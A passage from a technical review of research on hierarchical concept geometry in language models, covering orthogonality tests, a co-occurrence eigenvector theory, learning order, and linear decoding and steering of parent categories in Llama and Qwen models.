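Golechha and colleagues use an invented hierarchy to show how this overlap can arise without any meaning. For example, a vocabulary could have six tokens, the letters a to f, whose whitened vectors are orthogonal and have length 1. The tokens a, b and c are "bleggs", and d, e and f are "rubes". The bleggs are divided into three kinds with one token each: a is a "lant", b is a "nant" and c is a "blip".

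The vector for *lant* is simply the vector of a. For *blegg* we can take the average of its tokens, $(a+b+c)/3$, which has an inner product of 1/3 with each of a, b and c and of 0 with d, e and f. Its squared length is also 1/3, so the membership readout is 1 for every blegg and 0 for every rube, as the theory requires. The right angles follow:

| What should be at right angles | Inner product |
|---|---|
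| *blegg* and the step from *blegg* to *lant* | 1/3 − 1/3 = 0 |
| *blegg* and the step from *nant* to *lant* | 1/3 − 1/3 = 0 |
| The step from *rube* to *blegg* and the step from *nant* to *lant* | (1/3 − 0) − (1/3 − 0) = 0 |

The post uses the sum $a+b+c$ for *blegg*, which makes the first inner product 1 − 3 = −2. The example works only with the average.

Any other grouping of the letters would work equally well, because the overlap comes from every lant also being on the list of bleggs. Adding the *blegg* vector to an activation also has the right effect on predictions. It raises the scores of a, b and c by 1/3 each, which leaves the odds between a lant and a nant unchanged. The objection therefore also applies to Park et al.'s interventions, such as adding the plant-to-animal vector, because they fitted those vectors to all the words whose odds they then measured.

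### Why any few categories form a polytope

The tips of three vectors form a triangle unless they lie on one line, and the tips of three random vectors in 2,048 dimensions practically never line up. So the triangle formed by the vectors for *mammal*, *bird* and *fish* is no evidence about animals.

We should also expect other vectors to lie outside the polytope. Six corners span at most five dimensions, and a random point has no chance of landing in that flat slice of the space. Having more corners than dimensions makes little difference. Let $z$ and the corners be random vectors of length 1. The inner product of $z$ with each corner is only about 0.02 in size. Every point inside the polytope is a weighted average of the corners, so its inner product with $z$ cannot exceed the largest of these small numbers. The inner product of $z$ with itself is 1, so $z$ lies outside. Golechha and colleagues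 cite a theorem by Bárány and Füredi which implies that a random point would be likely to fall inside only with on the order of $2^{1024}/2048$ corners, or about $10^{305}$.

A member of Park et al.'s team replied in the comments that their contribution was to give concept vectors a length, from which the polytopes follow. The reply added that the theory also predicts where individual words should be. Each category's words should cluster at its own corner, although in Gemma they are somewhat dispersed. This is a stronger prediction than the existence of a triangle, but the published plot can't test it because the researchers fitted the corners to the same words they plotted.

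### Words the fit has not seen

With 2,048 dimensions and a hundred words, there is almost always a vector that has the same inner product with every word, whatever the words are. One reader of *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* noticed a related problem in the plots of animals and mammals. The fit for *animal* includes all the mammal words, so those words end up on the positive side of both axes by construction. The reader asked why anyone would expect the plot for nonsense categories to look different.

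Testing on held-out words avoids this problem, and the invented categories fail that test. If we fit the *blegg* vector to a and b only, it becomes $(a+b)/2$, and the readout for c is 0. Nothing about a and b indicates that c belongs with them. In Gemma, held-out words passed the test for most WordNet concepts but failed it after Park et al. shuffled the vectors. High dimensions and whitening cannot explain this difference, because the shuffled vectors have the same number of dimensions and the same covariance.

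The same reasoning explains why separate samples destroyed the right angles in the shuffled data. Suppose again that every word has a random vector orthogonal to all the others, and that concept vectors are averages. If the researcher samples 70% of the words for the parent and, separately, 70% for the child, about 70% of the child's sampled words are also in the parent's sample. Only these shared words contribute to the inner product, so $p^{\top}z$ is $0.7\|p\|^2$ instead of $\|p\|^2$. If the parent's sample has $N$ words and the child's has $M$, the cosine is

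$$\cos(p,\, z-p) = \frac{-0.3}{\sqrt{N/M - 0.4}}.$$

This gives −0.24 for a child with half of its parent's words and −0.19 for one with a third, in line with the roughly −0.2 that Park et al. measured. Gemma's real vectors stayed orthogonal because even the child's words missing from the parent's sample had readouts near 1 for the parent.

When concept vectors are averages, the parent vector is at a right angle to the step from parent to child exactly when the child's words have an average readout of 1 for the parent. Park et al.'s fitted vectors are not exactly averages, but the two results are closely related, so they should not count as independent evidence. The evidence about language is that the fitted *animal* vector can also be used to identify animals that were not on the list. Golechha and colleagues do not discuss this test with separate samples in their longer post, and their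 examples do not refute it.

### Should opposites be orthogonal?

The emotion words also raise the question of whether whitened vectors are useful for steering a model. If *joy* and *sadness* are orthogonal, subtracting the *sadness* vector makes sad words less likely but does not make joyful words more likely. Golechha and colleagues conclude that whitening "makes steering both ways impossible".

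The right angle itself is doubtful. In the comments on *The geometry of feelings and nonsense in large language models*, the member of Park et al.'s team pointed out that the plot used the vectors for *sadness* and for emotions in general, and that nobody had estimated a vector for *joy*. The commenter then estimated one from the same word lists. Its cosine with *sadness* was 0.22, ten times the typical size for random vectors. The cosine between *sadness* and the step from *joy* to *sadness* was 0.68, so *sadness* is not orthogonal to *joy* or to the step between them. The positive cosine between *sadness* and *joy* makes sense if they share a component for emotion, as *mammal* and *bird* share one for *animal*.

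Park et al. also argued by email that *joy* and *sadness* need not point in opposite directions, because some contexts make both words more likely. The critics described the new shuffling controls as much better but remained concerned about steering. According to the theory, one can steer from sadness to joy by adding *joy* minus *sadness*, which raises the scores of joyful words and lowers those of sad words even if the two vectors are orthogonal. This requires a vector for each emotion, whereas the critics hoped to use a single vector in both directions.

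Without whitening, mutually exclusive concepts often have opposing vectors. Nicolson and colleagues trained image networks on synthetic pictures of single-coloured shapes and used linear classifiers to find concept vectors in the networks' activations. The cosines between colour vectors were often negative, so the vector for *red* also encoded "not blue" and "not green". When red and triangles appeared only together in the training pictures, the vectors for *red* and *triangle* became almost as similar as two separately fitted vectors for *red*.

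Whitening can turn near-opposites into orthogonal vectors, as in the four-word example above, but it may not be the only reason for the contrast with Gemma. If three vectors of equal length sum to zero, the cosine between any two is −0.5. The vectors for three colours that together cover all the shapes roughly meet these conditions when measured from their average. Joy and sadness words, however, are a tiny part of Gemma's vocabulary, so their vectors don't have to sum to zero.

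### Random parents and invented families

Nava and Wyart repeated the parent-child test in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026). They used Gemma-2B, with separate samples of words for each concept, and the cosines between parents and the steps to their children again clustered near 0. When they replaced each parent with a randomly chosen concept, the cosines moved far from 0.

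The random parents show that two unrelated concepts fail the test, but an invented family can still pass it. In the six-letter example, the cosine between *blegg* and the step from *blegg* to *lant* is 0. Replacing *blegg* with the wrong parent, *rube*, gives an inner product of −1/3 and a cosine of −0.5. The true parent therefore passes and the random one fails, even though the categories are meaningless. Ruling out invented families requires combining separate samples with shuffled vectors. Nava and Wyart include this control in an appendix, shuffling the vectors across the whole vocabulary, and the cosines again move away from 0.

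They also ran the test on vectors that did not come from a language model. Using Wikipedia, they measured how often words occur near each other, relative to how common the words are, and how this falls as the words get farther apart in WordNet. They fitted an exponential curve to the decline and constructed 2,048-dimensional vectors whose inner products follow it. These vectors reflect only a word's position in the WordNet tree. Parents were again nearly orthogonal to the steps to their children, and random parents were not. Held-out words also had larger projections onto their concept's vector than random words did, although the results varied more than in Gemma.

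The right angles in the constructed vectors were not exact, even though the vectors contained no noise. In Park et al.'s theory, by contrast, any deviation from a right angle is an imperfection of the trained model. The result also means that a model can pass the parent-child test without a special mechanism for hierarchy, as long as its word vectors become less similar the farther apart the words are in the tree.

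## Why does training arrange concepts from broad to narrow?

When Nava and Wyart built vectors using only distances in the WordNet tree, the vectors passed the parent-child test. The theory behind that experiment, presented in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, also predicts that the directions along which word vectors vary most separate the broadest categories, while directions with less variation separate finer ones. The exception is one direction that reflects a word's level in the tree.

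### From word counts to vectors

The theory is about word2vec, the method behind the 2013 finding on "king" and "queen". Word2vec goes through a large text and adjusts the word vectors so that words that often occur near each other get large inner products. Earlier work had shown that the resulting vectors approximately factor a table of co-occurrence statistics. If $P_{ij}$ is the probability that two neighbouring words are $i$ and $j$, and $P_i$ and $P_j$ are the probabilities of the single words, the table's entries are

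$$M_{ij} = \frac{P_{ij} - P_iP_j}{\frac{1}{2}\left(P_{ij} + P_iP_j\right)}.$$

The entry is 0 when two words appear together as often as expected by chance, and 1 when they appear together three times as often as expected. It never exceeds 2.

An eigenvector of $M$ is a pattern of numbers, one per word, that multiplication by $M$ only rescales. The scaling factor is its eigenvalue. Word2vec with $d$ dimensions keeps the $d$ patterns with the largest eigenvalues and drops the rest. Each word's coordinates are its entries in the kept patterns, each multiplied by the square root of that pattern's eigenvalue.

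Nava and Wyart assume that $M_{ij}$ depends only on the distance $d$ between the two words in the tree, and that it is positive and shrinks as the distance grows. On Wikipedia this holds on average. They fitted the curve $1.967\,e^{-1.235\,d}$, in which each further step in the tree reduces $M_{ij}$ to about 29% of its previous value. The decline persists among pairs whose closest common ancestor lies at the same depth, so distance matters in addition to how specific the shared category is. Individual pairs deviate from the average, and Nava and Wyart treat these deviations as noise.

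### A tree with seven words

For a small example, let *organism* have the children *plant* and *animal*, let *plant* have the children *flower* and *tree*, and let *animal* have the children *bird* and *fish*. Set $M_{ij} = 2^{-d}$. A word then has an entry of 1 with itself, 1/2 with its parent and 1/4 with its sibling, while *flower* and *bird*, four steps apart, have an entry of 1/16. The four strongest eigenvectors are as follows, with each pattern scaled so that its largest entry is 1:

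| Eigenvalue | organism | plant | animal | flower | tree | bird | fish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.64 | 1 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 1.5 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| 0.75 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |

To check the second pattern at *flower*, add up the entries of *flower* with the plant words and subtract its entries with the animal words:

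$$1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{4} - \tfrac{1}{8} - \tfrac{1}{16} - \tfrac{1}{16} = 1.5.$$

The same sum for the contrast between *flower* and *tree* is only $1 - 1/4 = 0.75$. The split at the root is stronger because *plant* and *tree* both add to the total for *flower*, and the animals are too far away to subtract much.

A two-dimensional embedding places *flower* and *tree* at (0.51, 0.5) and *bird* and *fish* at (0.51, −0.5), so it separates plants from animals but not birds from fish. Separating both pairs of siblings takes two more dimensions. Leaving out the lower splits also adds the least error when reconstructing $M$. Each omitted pattern adds the square of its eigenvalue to the squared error, which is 2.25 for the plant-animal split and 0.56 for each lower split.

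### The two theorems

The theorems cover perfect binary trees of any depth, in which every word above the bottom level has two children and all branches are equally long. According to the first theorem, if $M_{ij}$ depends only on tree distance, we can choose the eigenvectors so that each is either a level pattern or a split pattern. A level pattern gives the same value to all words on the same level, like the first row of the table. A split pattern belongs to one branching point. Below that point, it gives the same value to words on the same side and level, and opposite values to the two sides. It is zero everywhere else.

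The proof uses the tree's symmetry. Swapping the two branches below *plant* changes no distances, so every word outside those branches is as far from *flower* as from *tree*. When we multiply the pattern "*flower* minus *tree*" by $M$, the contributions from *flower* and *tree* cancel at every such word, and the result is again a multiple of "*flower* minus *tree*". The same argument works for larger branches, where each word on one side has a mirror image on the other. Multiplying by $M$ therefore turns a split pattern at one branching point into another split pattern at the same point, and a level pattern into another level pattern. The level patterns form one family, and the split patterns at each branching point form another. These families are perpendicular to each other and together span the whole space. The example has three independent level patterns, two split patterns at the root,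 and one each at *plant* and *animal*, for a total of seven. We can therefore look for eigenvectors within each family separately.

The second theorem puts the eigenvectors in order, and it needs the entries of $M$ to be positive and to fall strictly with distance. The largest eigenvalue then belongs to a level pattern whose entries are all positive. At each branching point, the leading split pattern has one sign throughout each side. If $\lambda_1^{(h)}$ is the leading eigenvalue for a split with $h$ levels below it, then in a tree of depth $L$

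$$\lambda_1^{(L)} \ge \lambda_1^{(L-1)} \ge \dots \ge \lambda_1^{(1)},$$

so broader splits never come after narrower ones.

The order follows from the way the calculations nest. The root of the example has two split patterns, one contrasting *plant* with *animal* and the other contrasting the four words at the bottom. On these two patterns $M$ acts as the matrix

$$A^{(2)} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.75 & 0.53 \\ 0.53 & 1.125 \end{pmatrix}.$$

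For a split with one level below it, the calculation uses only the matrix's upper left entry, 0.75. The largest eigenvalue of a symmetric matrix is never smaller than that of its upper left block, and for this matrix it is 1.5.

Nava and Wyart extend the result to trees in which every word has the same number of children (three or more). WordNet's branches differ in size and shape, so the exact symmetry fails, and whether the pattern still holds has to be tested.

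### Testing the order on WordNet

Nava and Wyart's tests used 11,735 nouns that appear both in WordNet and as single tokens in Gemma's vocabulary, each matched to one sense. They computed word2vec's vectors directly from the eigenvectors of $M$ instead of training the model, and kept 2,048 dimensions to match Gemma-2B. As an illustration, they chose a tree of organisms like the one above, in which both these vectors and Gemma's unembedding vectors show the expected sequence. The first eigenvector has the same sign for all words, the second separates plants from animals, and the next two capture the splits within plants and within animals.

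The systematic test uses perfect binary trees of depth 3, with 15 words each. WordNet has only 21 words from which such trees can be built under these conditions, and for each of them Nava and Wyart sampled up to 5,000 trees. They compared the eigenvectors of the measured inner products with those of the fitted curve. Because splits at the same level have equal eigenvalues in theory, noise can mix their eigenvectors freely, so the comparison is between the spaces that the top $k$ eigenvectors span:

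$$g(k) = \frac{1}{k}\left\|U_k^{\top}V_k\right\|_F^2,$$

where $U_k$ contains the measured eigenvectors and $V_k$ the predicted ones. The score is 1 if the two spaces coincide and averages $k/15$ for a random space.

Both sets of vectors scored well above a baseline that shuffled the vectors among all words. They also beat a stricter baseline that rearranged only the 15 vectors within each tree, so the score depends on each word's position in the tree. The result for Gemma held with and without whitening. With trees of depth 2, the number of usable roots rose to 144, and most of them still beat the stricter baseline. The alignment was much weaker in activations from the middle layers of Gemma and Llama, but still above the baselines.

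The agreement with the word2vec vectors is partly built in, since both they and the fitted curve come from the same Wikipedia counts. Gemma is the better test because Google trained it on other text and for a different task, and nothing in the procedure forces its vectors to follow a curve fitted to Wikipedia. The theory does not explain why they follow it anyway, because it does not cover how a transformer's training produces these vectors. It also leaves out ambiguous words such as "crane", which have no single place in the tree from which to measure distance.

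### From strength to order in time

The theorems rank distinctions by their strength in the trained vectors, not by the order in which a network learns them. *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018) had already connected strength to learning order for a simpler network. That network takes the identity of an item, such as a canary, and learns to output the item's properties. It is called a deep linear network because it multiplies the input by two weight matrices in turn, with no nonlinear function between them. A single matrix could compute the same function, but it would learn differently.

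In a slightly enlarged version of their example, a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose all grow. The canary and the salmon move, the oak and the rose have roots, and each item has one property of its own, which is flying, swimming, bark or petals. A singular value decomposition breaks the table of items and properties into modes, each pairing a pattern over the items with a pattern over the properties. A mode's singular value measures how much of the table it accounts for. The mode common to all four items has a singular value of 2.65, the contrast between animals and plants has 1.73, and the canary–salmon and oak–rose contrasts have 1 each.

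Suppose that training starts from small random weights, and let $a$ be the strength that a mode with singular value $s$ has reached so far. In the two-layer network and the one-layer network, it grows as

$$\tau\frac{da}{dt} = 2a\,(s - a) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \tau\frac{da}{dt} = s - a,$$

where $\tau$ sets the time scale. The extra factor of $a$ appears because a mode's strength in the two-layer network is a product of one contribution from each layer, and each layer's updates are proportional to the other's contribution. A mode therefore barely grows at first and then accelerates, at a rate that depends on $s$. If it starts at a small value $\varepsilon$, it comes within $\varepsilon$ of its final strength after a time of $(\tau/s)\ln(s/\varepsilon)$. With one layer, the time is $\tau\ln(s/\varepsilon)$, which hardly depends on $s$. For $\varepsilon = 0.001$, in units of $\tau$:

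| Mode | Singular value | Time with two layers | Time with one layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| What all four items share | 2.65 | 3.0 | 7.9 |
| Animals against plants | 1.73 | 4.3 | 7.5 |
| Canary against salmon, oak against rose | 1 | 6.9 | 6.9 |

The two-layer network can thus, at one stage, tell animals from plants but not a canary from a salmon. Its output for "can fly" is then 0.5 for both animals, so its error about salmon has temporarily grown. Saxe and colleagues compare this with young children who believe that worms have bones. They proved that the one-layer network never makes such errors.

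They also generated properties by passing them down an evolutionary tree with occasional mutations. Broader splits again had larger singular values, which showed that the order does not depend on a hand-picked table.

Language models don't receive tables of properties, but *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction* (Zhao and Thrampoulidis, 2025) identifies a comparable table in the text itself, recording which words ever follow which contexts. If a model can place its context vectors freely and trains on squared error, it follows the equations above and learns each mode in a time inversely proportional to the mode's singular value. Real language models train on cross-entropy instead, and nobody has solved the equations for that case because the modes interfere with each other. Zhao and Thrampoulidis therefore also trained a two-layer transformer on sentences such as "The organism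 that grows roots is…". By epoch 20 (20 passes through the data), it could tell contexts that fit any animal from contexts that fit any plant. It learned narrower classes, such as things that live in water, between epochs 40 and 200.

### Do larger networks follow this order?

Image networks provide the clearest confirmation. In *Hypernym Bias*, Malashin, Yachnaya and Mullin (2025) trained classifiers on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a photograph collection organised by WordNet. They measured how often the predicted class fell into the correct one of three large groups: artifacts, animals and everything else. ResNet-50, a standard image network, reached 95% of its final accuracy on these groups in 6 epochs, compared with 64 epochs for three random groups of the same sizes. Group size therefore cannot explain why it learned the WordNet groups sooner. Three other architectures also learned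 the WordNet groups first.

The hierarchy in these classifiers was strongest midway through training. The correlation between distances in the network and distances in WordNet rose quickly in the first five epochs, peaked at about 0.6 and then declined. Malashin and colleagues link the decline to a known end state of classifiers in which all classes are equally far apart. The 1,000 labels are separate, and once a classifier predicts them all correctly, training does not reward keeping similar classes together. In a language model, similar words continue to share contexts, which may be why the hierarchy is still present in Gemma's vectors after training.

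Small language models tested on known word categories show the same order. *Developmental approach reveals the statistical learning of Neural Language Models* (2026) describes a transformer trained for 150,000 steps on an artificial grammar with three levels of word categories. It had learned the broadest categories by step 24,000, the middle ones by step 69,000 and the narrowest by step 134,000. The results are less uniform for real verbs. In *Humans and transformer LMs* (2026), predictions for two verb classes began to differ from those for a comparison class 50 steps before predictions for verbs within the same class began to differ from each other. For two other classes, both differences began at the same time. The differences within a class did not come first in any case.

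There is less evidence from larger language models. *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen et al., 2026) fitted probes to the unembedding vectors of Pythia-160M for 35 broad WordNet categories, such as nouns for animals. All 35 became readable by step 1,000, less than 1% into training. This shows that broad categories appear early, but the paper did not test narrower ones, which might have appeared just as early.

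Orhan, Diego-Simón and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence of Phonemic, Syntactic, and Semantic Representations in Artificial Neural Networks*, come closer to a direct test. They trained linear probes to recover the WordNet distances between nouns from the activations of Pythia and Llama 2 models. The correlation on unseen words reached 0.29 in the largest Pythia model they used and 0.41 in the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2. Two dimensions were enough to place the largest categories, while smaller ones needed more, much as the co-occurrence theory would suggest. But when they tracked the probe results over the course of the models' training, they found no sequence from broad to narrow categories. Given the modest correlations, the probes may be too coarse to detect one, but so far nobody has directly confirmed that a large language model learns broad categories before narrow ones.

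It is also hard to measure when a model learns a concept. In Pythia-6.9B, He et al. could read from the final activations whether a subject was singular or plural by step 512, when the model still chose between singular and plural verbs at chance. The unembedding vectors had not yet developed enough to use this information. In small models, raising the learning rate of these vectors alone made them develop sooner. A study that uses a model's predictions to date concepts may therefore be measuring how fast the output layer learns.

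A network could learn word endings before meanings and still learn *animal* before *dog*. Several studies that seem to contradict the broad-to-narrow order concern the steps from spelling to meaning and from parts to wholes. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) traces a shift from units that detect suffixes and irregular plurals to units with more abstract grammatical roles. In *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026), models learn the forms of words before their meanings. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) examines diffusion models for text, which produce longer coherent passages as training goes on. *How a Bilingual LM Becomes Bilingual* (2025) is harder to reconcile with the theory, because it finds that sparse autoencoder latents for single tokens become common before latents for groups of related words.

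### Does a statistical origin make the geometry less useful?

Park et al. derived the right angles from what adding a concept vector to an activation should do. Nava and Wyart get nearly the same angles from word counts, and conclude that the organisation "may be useful for function, but is not driven by it". One interpretation is that the geometry is a by-product of fitting co-occurrences. Any model that fits them would then have it, so finding it in Gemma would not be evidence that Gemma uses it. Ravichander and colleagues probed for tense and found that networks can encode structure they don't need.

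On the other reading, a statistical explanation of the geometry also partly explains its use, because co-occurrence is a large part of what a language model has to predict. The plant-animal split has a large eigenvalue because ignoring it would cause large errors. At the output layer, adding the vector for *animal* raises the odds of animal words regardless of where the vector came from. For earlier layers, Orhan and colleagues point out that any later step can easily read information from a linear subspace. Shared directions can also help a network generalise. The process that makes a network briefly predict that a salmon has wings would also let it infer that an animal it has just learned to recognise can move.

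The second reading is convincing for the output layer, but for the middle layers it shows only that the hierarchy would be easy to use. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* therefore examines whether hierarchical relations in those layers are linear and whether they affect the model's behaviour.

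## Do the middle layers hold hierarchies, and do a model's answers depend on them?

Park et al. fitted their concept vectors to the vocabulary, which limited them to the output layer and single-token words. In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026) instead start from a step in the model's own computation. To continue "Osaka is part of", the model has to turn its activation for "Osaka" into something that makes "Japan" likely. Their method, Linear Hierarchical Encoding, approximates this step with a matrix, then uses the matrix in reverse to find a vector for *Japan* among the activations for cities.

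### From the city to the country and back

Let $s$ be the activation at the last token of "Osaka" in a middle layer, and let $o$ be the activation for "Japan" in a later layer, averaged over the tokens of the name. In Llama 3.1 8B, these are layers 12 and 21 of 32. The layers in between are nonlinear, but a small change in $s$ changes $o$ almost linearly. The Jacobian matrix describes this change. Its entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the change in the $i$-th entry of $o$ per unit of change in the $j$-th entry of $s$. Sakata and colleagues compute the Jacobian for eight pairs of a child and its parent and take the average, $W$. With an average constant $b$, this gives the linear map

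$$R(s) = Ws + b.$$

They fit a separate map for each domain and level, such as one from cities to countries and another from countries to regions.

Reversing the map is harder, because many input directions barely affect the output of $W$. Suppose activations have two entries, $W$ doubles the first and multiplies the second by 0.01, and $b$ is (1, 0). If "Japan" has the activation (3, 0.5), the exact inverse is ((3 − 1)/2, 0.5/0.01) = (1, 50). The second entry dominates this vector even though it has almost no influence on the parent. The researchers therefore use a low-rank inverse $W^{\dagger}$, which keeps only the input directions that affect the output most and sets the others to zero. In the example, this gives (1, 0). For Llama 3.1 8B, they keep 160 of 4,096 directions.

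To get the vector $v_c$ for a parent $c$, they average $W^{\dagger}(o - b)$ over several prompts in which $c$ is the right answer, and scale the average to length 1. To decode a child's parent, they pick the $v_c$ that has the largest inner product with the child's activation. To change the parent from $c$ to $c'$, they edit the child's last token in every layer:

$$h \leftarrow h + \beta\,\|h\|\,(v_{c'} - v_c).$$

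The factor $\beta$ is 0.085 for Llama 3.1 8B and slightly larger for the other models. An edit succeeds if the new parent becomes more probable than the old one.

Because $v_c$ comes from the parent's own activation, a map fitted to European countries can also produce a vector for *Japan*. Sakata and colleagues therefore cut each tree just below the root and test the map on branches it wasn't fitted to. For places, they fit the map on Europe, the Americas and Oceania and test it on Asia and Africa. The vector for *Japan* still requires prompts that pair Japanese cities with Japan, so the test measures whether the map generalises, not whether the method can discover a new country without such prompts.

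### Decoding and changing parents

The experiments use two Llama models and two Qwen3 models from Alibaba, with 3 to 14 billion parameters. The five domains are places, people, organisations, organisms and research topics. Babe Ruth, for example, falls under *baseball player*, which falls under *athlete*. Sakata and colleagues kept only the relations that a model could already identify in a multiple-choice question. For Llama 3.1 8B, about 25,000 of 28,000 places passed this filter, but fewer than half of the 4,464 research topics did.

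They compared their method with two simpler ones. One uses the average activation of a parent's children as the parent's vector. The other is a support vector machine, a standard linear classifier that separates classes by the widest possible margin. It cannot predict a parent that is missing from its training data, so they gave it some of the test data as an advantage. These are the averages over the five domains for Llama 3.1 8B:

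| Method | Correct parent decoded | Successful edits |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the children | 40% | 16% |
| Support vector machine | 55% | 35% |
| Linear Hierarchical Encoding | 75% | 56% |

When the researchers replaced the edit with a random vector of the same length, only 0.14% of the edits succeeded, so the edit's direction matters and not just its size. As another control, they gave every test item a wrong parent, keeping the number of items per parent the same where possible, and accuracy fell from 75% to 0.7%. Always guessing the most common parent would score about the same with right and wrong labels, so this control rules out such guessing. A control in the style of Hewitt and Liang would also require refitting the maps to the wrong labels, which the researchers did not do.

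A successful edit may not change the model's answer, because a third option may still be the most probable. In a separate test on Llama 3.1 8B, the new parent was the most probable option in 31% of the questions, up from 1% before the edit. Edits can also damage unrelated knowledge. When Sakata and colleagues applied the same vectors to items under a third parent, the model lost 21% of its correct answers, compared with 19% for the support vector machine's vectors.

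The decoded levels sometimes contradict each other. For the Chinese city of Leping, the method gave the wrong country, India, but the correct region and continent, Eastern Asia and Asia. It correctly placed dolphins in Cetacea, the group of whales and dolphins, but placed Cetacea among the fish. Each level is decoded with its own map, and the method does not require the answers to form a consistent path through the hierarchy.

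The successful edits are a stronger result than the linear decoding, which is not surprising by itself. Nava and Wyart point out that linear maps can also predict the vectors of general words from those of specific ones in word2vec, which has no middle layers.

### An invented taxonomy

With real places and animals, it is hard to know which facts a model read during training. Sobotka, Goliakova and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Taxonomies*, avoided this problem by inventing eight entities with names such as "bisder" and "ruper". They arranged the entities in a binary tree and gave each branching point two made-up properties that all the entities below it shared. They then continued training models from Pythia and OLMo 2, another open family, on ordinary text mixed with sentences about these properties. These sentences made up about 2 to 4% of the tokens and conveyed the categories only through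 the properties that entities shared.

After this training, the researchers clustered the entities by their activations in layer 8. The clusters reproduced the tree perfectly in the 16-layer OLMo 2 1B and almost perfectly in the 12-layer Pythia-160M. Before the training, the same procedure did not recover the tree from either model. A middle layer can therefore acquire a hierarchy from next-token prediction alone, as the theory of Saxe and colleagues would suggest, although that theory covers only much simpler networks.

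The models' predictions followed the tree too. During training, one entity also had a property that its closest sibling lacked. For the sibling, the models gave this property a higher probability than properties of entities from other categories. The difference disappeared when Sobotka and colleagues left out the shared properties.

The difference was smaller in larger models, both in Pythia (70 million to 2.8 billion parameters) and in OLMo 2 (1 to 7 billion). The larger models also memorised the individual facts faster. Sobotka and colleagues suspect that a model with enough capacity to store every fact separately needs categories less. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how strongly a much larger model would generalise from the same number of sentences. It also doesn't show whether the predictions depend on the clusters, because the two could develop together without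 one causing the other.

### Why do some models resist the edits?

In Sakata and colleagues' experiments, the ability to decode a parent does not predict how easily an edit can change it:

| Model | Correct parent decoded | Successful edits | Successful edits, organisms | Successful edits, research topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 84% | 57% | 63% | 17% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75% | 56% | 57% | 33% |
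| Qwen3 8B | 81% | 47% | 41% | 32% |
| Qwen3 14B | 74% | 35% | 12% | 24% |

Hierarchies are about as easy to decode from Qwen3 14B as from Llama 3.1 8B, but much harder to edit. For organisms in Qwen3 14B, Linear Hierarchical Encoding decodes the right parent 76% of the time, but only 12% of the edits succeed. One explanation is that the vectors capture information that is present in the activations but has little effect on the answer. Tuning the method more closely to the model's computation may not solve this, since the plain average of the children did slightly better than Linear Hierarchical Encoding in Qwen3 14B (55% against 53% for places, and 15% against 12% for organisms).

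Tiwari and colleagues narrowed a similar gap for their truth probe. When they also accounted for how strongly the latents activate, the share of flipped answers nearly tripled, to 17.6%. Choosing better directions can therefore recover some of the missing effect.

Another explanation is that some models are harder to steer in general. In *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026) steered words along contrasts such as beautiful against ugly. The effects were much weaker in the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 than in the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, even on the contrast being steered. Size cannot be the whole explanation, since Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 3B respond about equally well to the hierarchy edits. Later training also matters, since in both of these models the version trained to follow instructions scored 4 to 5 percentage points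 lower on decoding and 7 to 10 points lower on editing.

The results for research topics depend heavily on the prompt. The table above comes from multiple-choice questions that list possible parents. Sakata and colleagues also tried a prompt made of short sentences of the form "X is a Y", with the last one left unfinished. With this prompt, the share of successful edits for research topics rose to 34% in Llama 3.2 3B, 57% in Llama 3.1 8B and 60% in Qwen3 8B. The average across all five domains rose from 56% to 80% in Llama 3.1 8B. So the low multiple-choice scores do not mean that research topics lack usable vectors. The listed options may give the model another way to find the answer that editing the child's activation does not affect.

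### Which layers matter, and at which word?

Although the method reads a child's activation in a middle layer, its edits do most of their work earlier. Sakata and colleagues repeated the edits in Llama 3.1 8B with only some of the layers:

| Layers edited | Successful edits |
|---|---|
| All | 56% |
| 1–10 | 40% |
| 12–21 | 4% |
| 21–30 | 0.2% |

A likely reason is that attention has already copied the relevant information from the child's name to later positions in the prompt, so changing the name's activation after that point is too late to affect the answer. The middle layers may still use the hierarchy, but at a different word.

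Rodriguez, Mueller and Misra (2024), in *Characterizing the Role of Similarity in the Property Inferences of Language Models*, looked for where a model judges that one thing is a kind of another. They asked questions such as whether robins are "daxable", given that birds are. The word is meaningless, so the model has to rely on the relation between robins and birds. They then trained a rotation of the activation space to isolate the directions that carry this relation, copied the component in those directions from one question into another, and checked whether the answer changed as expected. For example, copying the component from the robin question into a question about whether orchids inherit the property from birds should change the answer from "no" to "yes".

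This worked best around the last token of the second noun, near layer 10 in Mistral 7B and in layers 10 to 20 of the 42 layers in Gemma-2-9B. The method did worse when the unrelated words "chart" and "view" replaced "yes" and "no", so the trained rotation was not just learning an arbitrary answer. The useful layers roughly match those in Llama. A noun's activation matters up to somewhere between a third and half of the way through the network.

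Later layers can matter more at the position where the model is about to produce a word. Leckie, Todd and Foster (2026), in *Signatures of semantic search in the activations of large language models*, had five models list animals. Like people, the models tend to name several animals of one category, such as sea animals, before switching to another. To make a model switch, the researchers used a Jacobian to translate the unembedding vector of a category label, such as "water", into a middle layer, and added the result to the activation. In Gemma-2-9B, the next animal belonged to the chosen category in up to 45% of trials, with the best result at layer 32.

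For most of the models, steering with category labels worked best in the middle or somewhat later layers. Steering with the average vector of the category's animals generally became more effective towards the end of the network, reaching 68% in Gemma-2-9B. This fits a progression from broad category to specific word. In unsteered models, the labels also became more active in the middle layers shortly before the model switched to the corresponding category. The experiment shows that models use groups of related words, but not necessarily is-a relations, since "water" is associated with sharks and whales but is not a category they belong to in WordNet's sense.

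### Does each domain have its own subspace?

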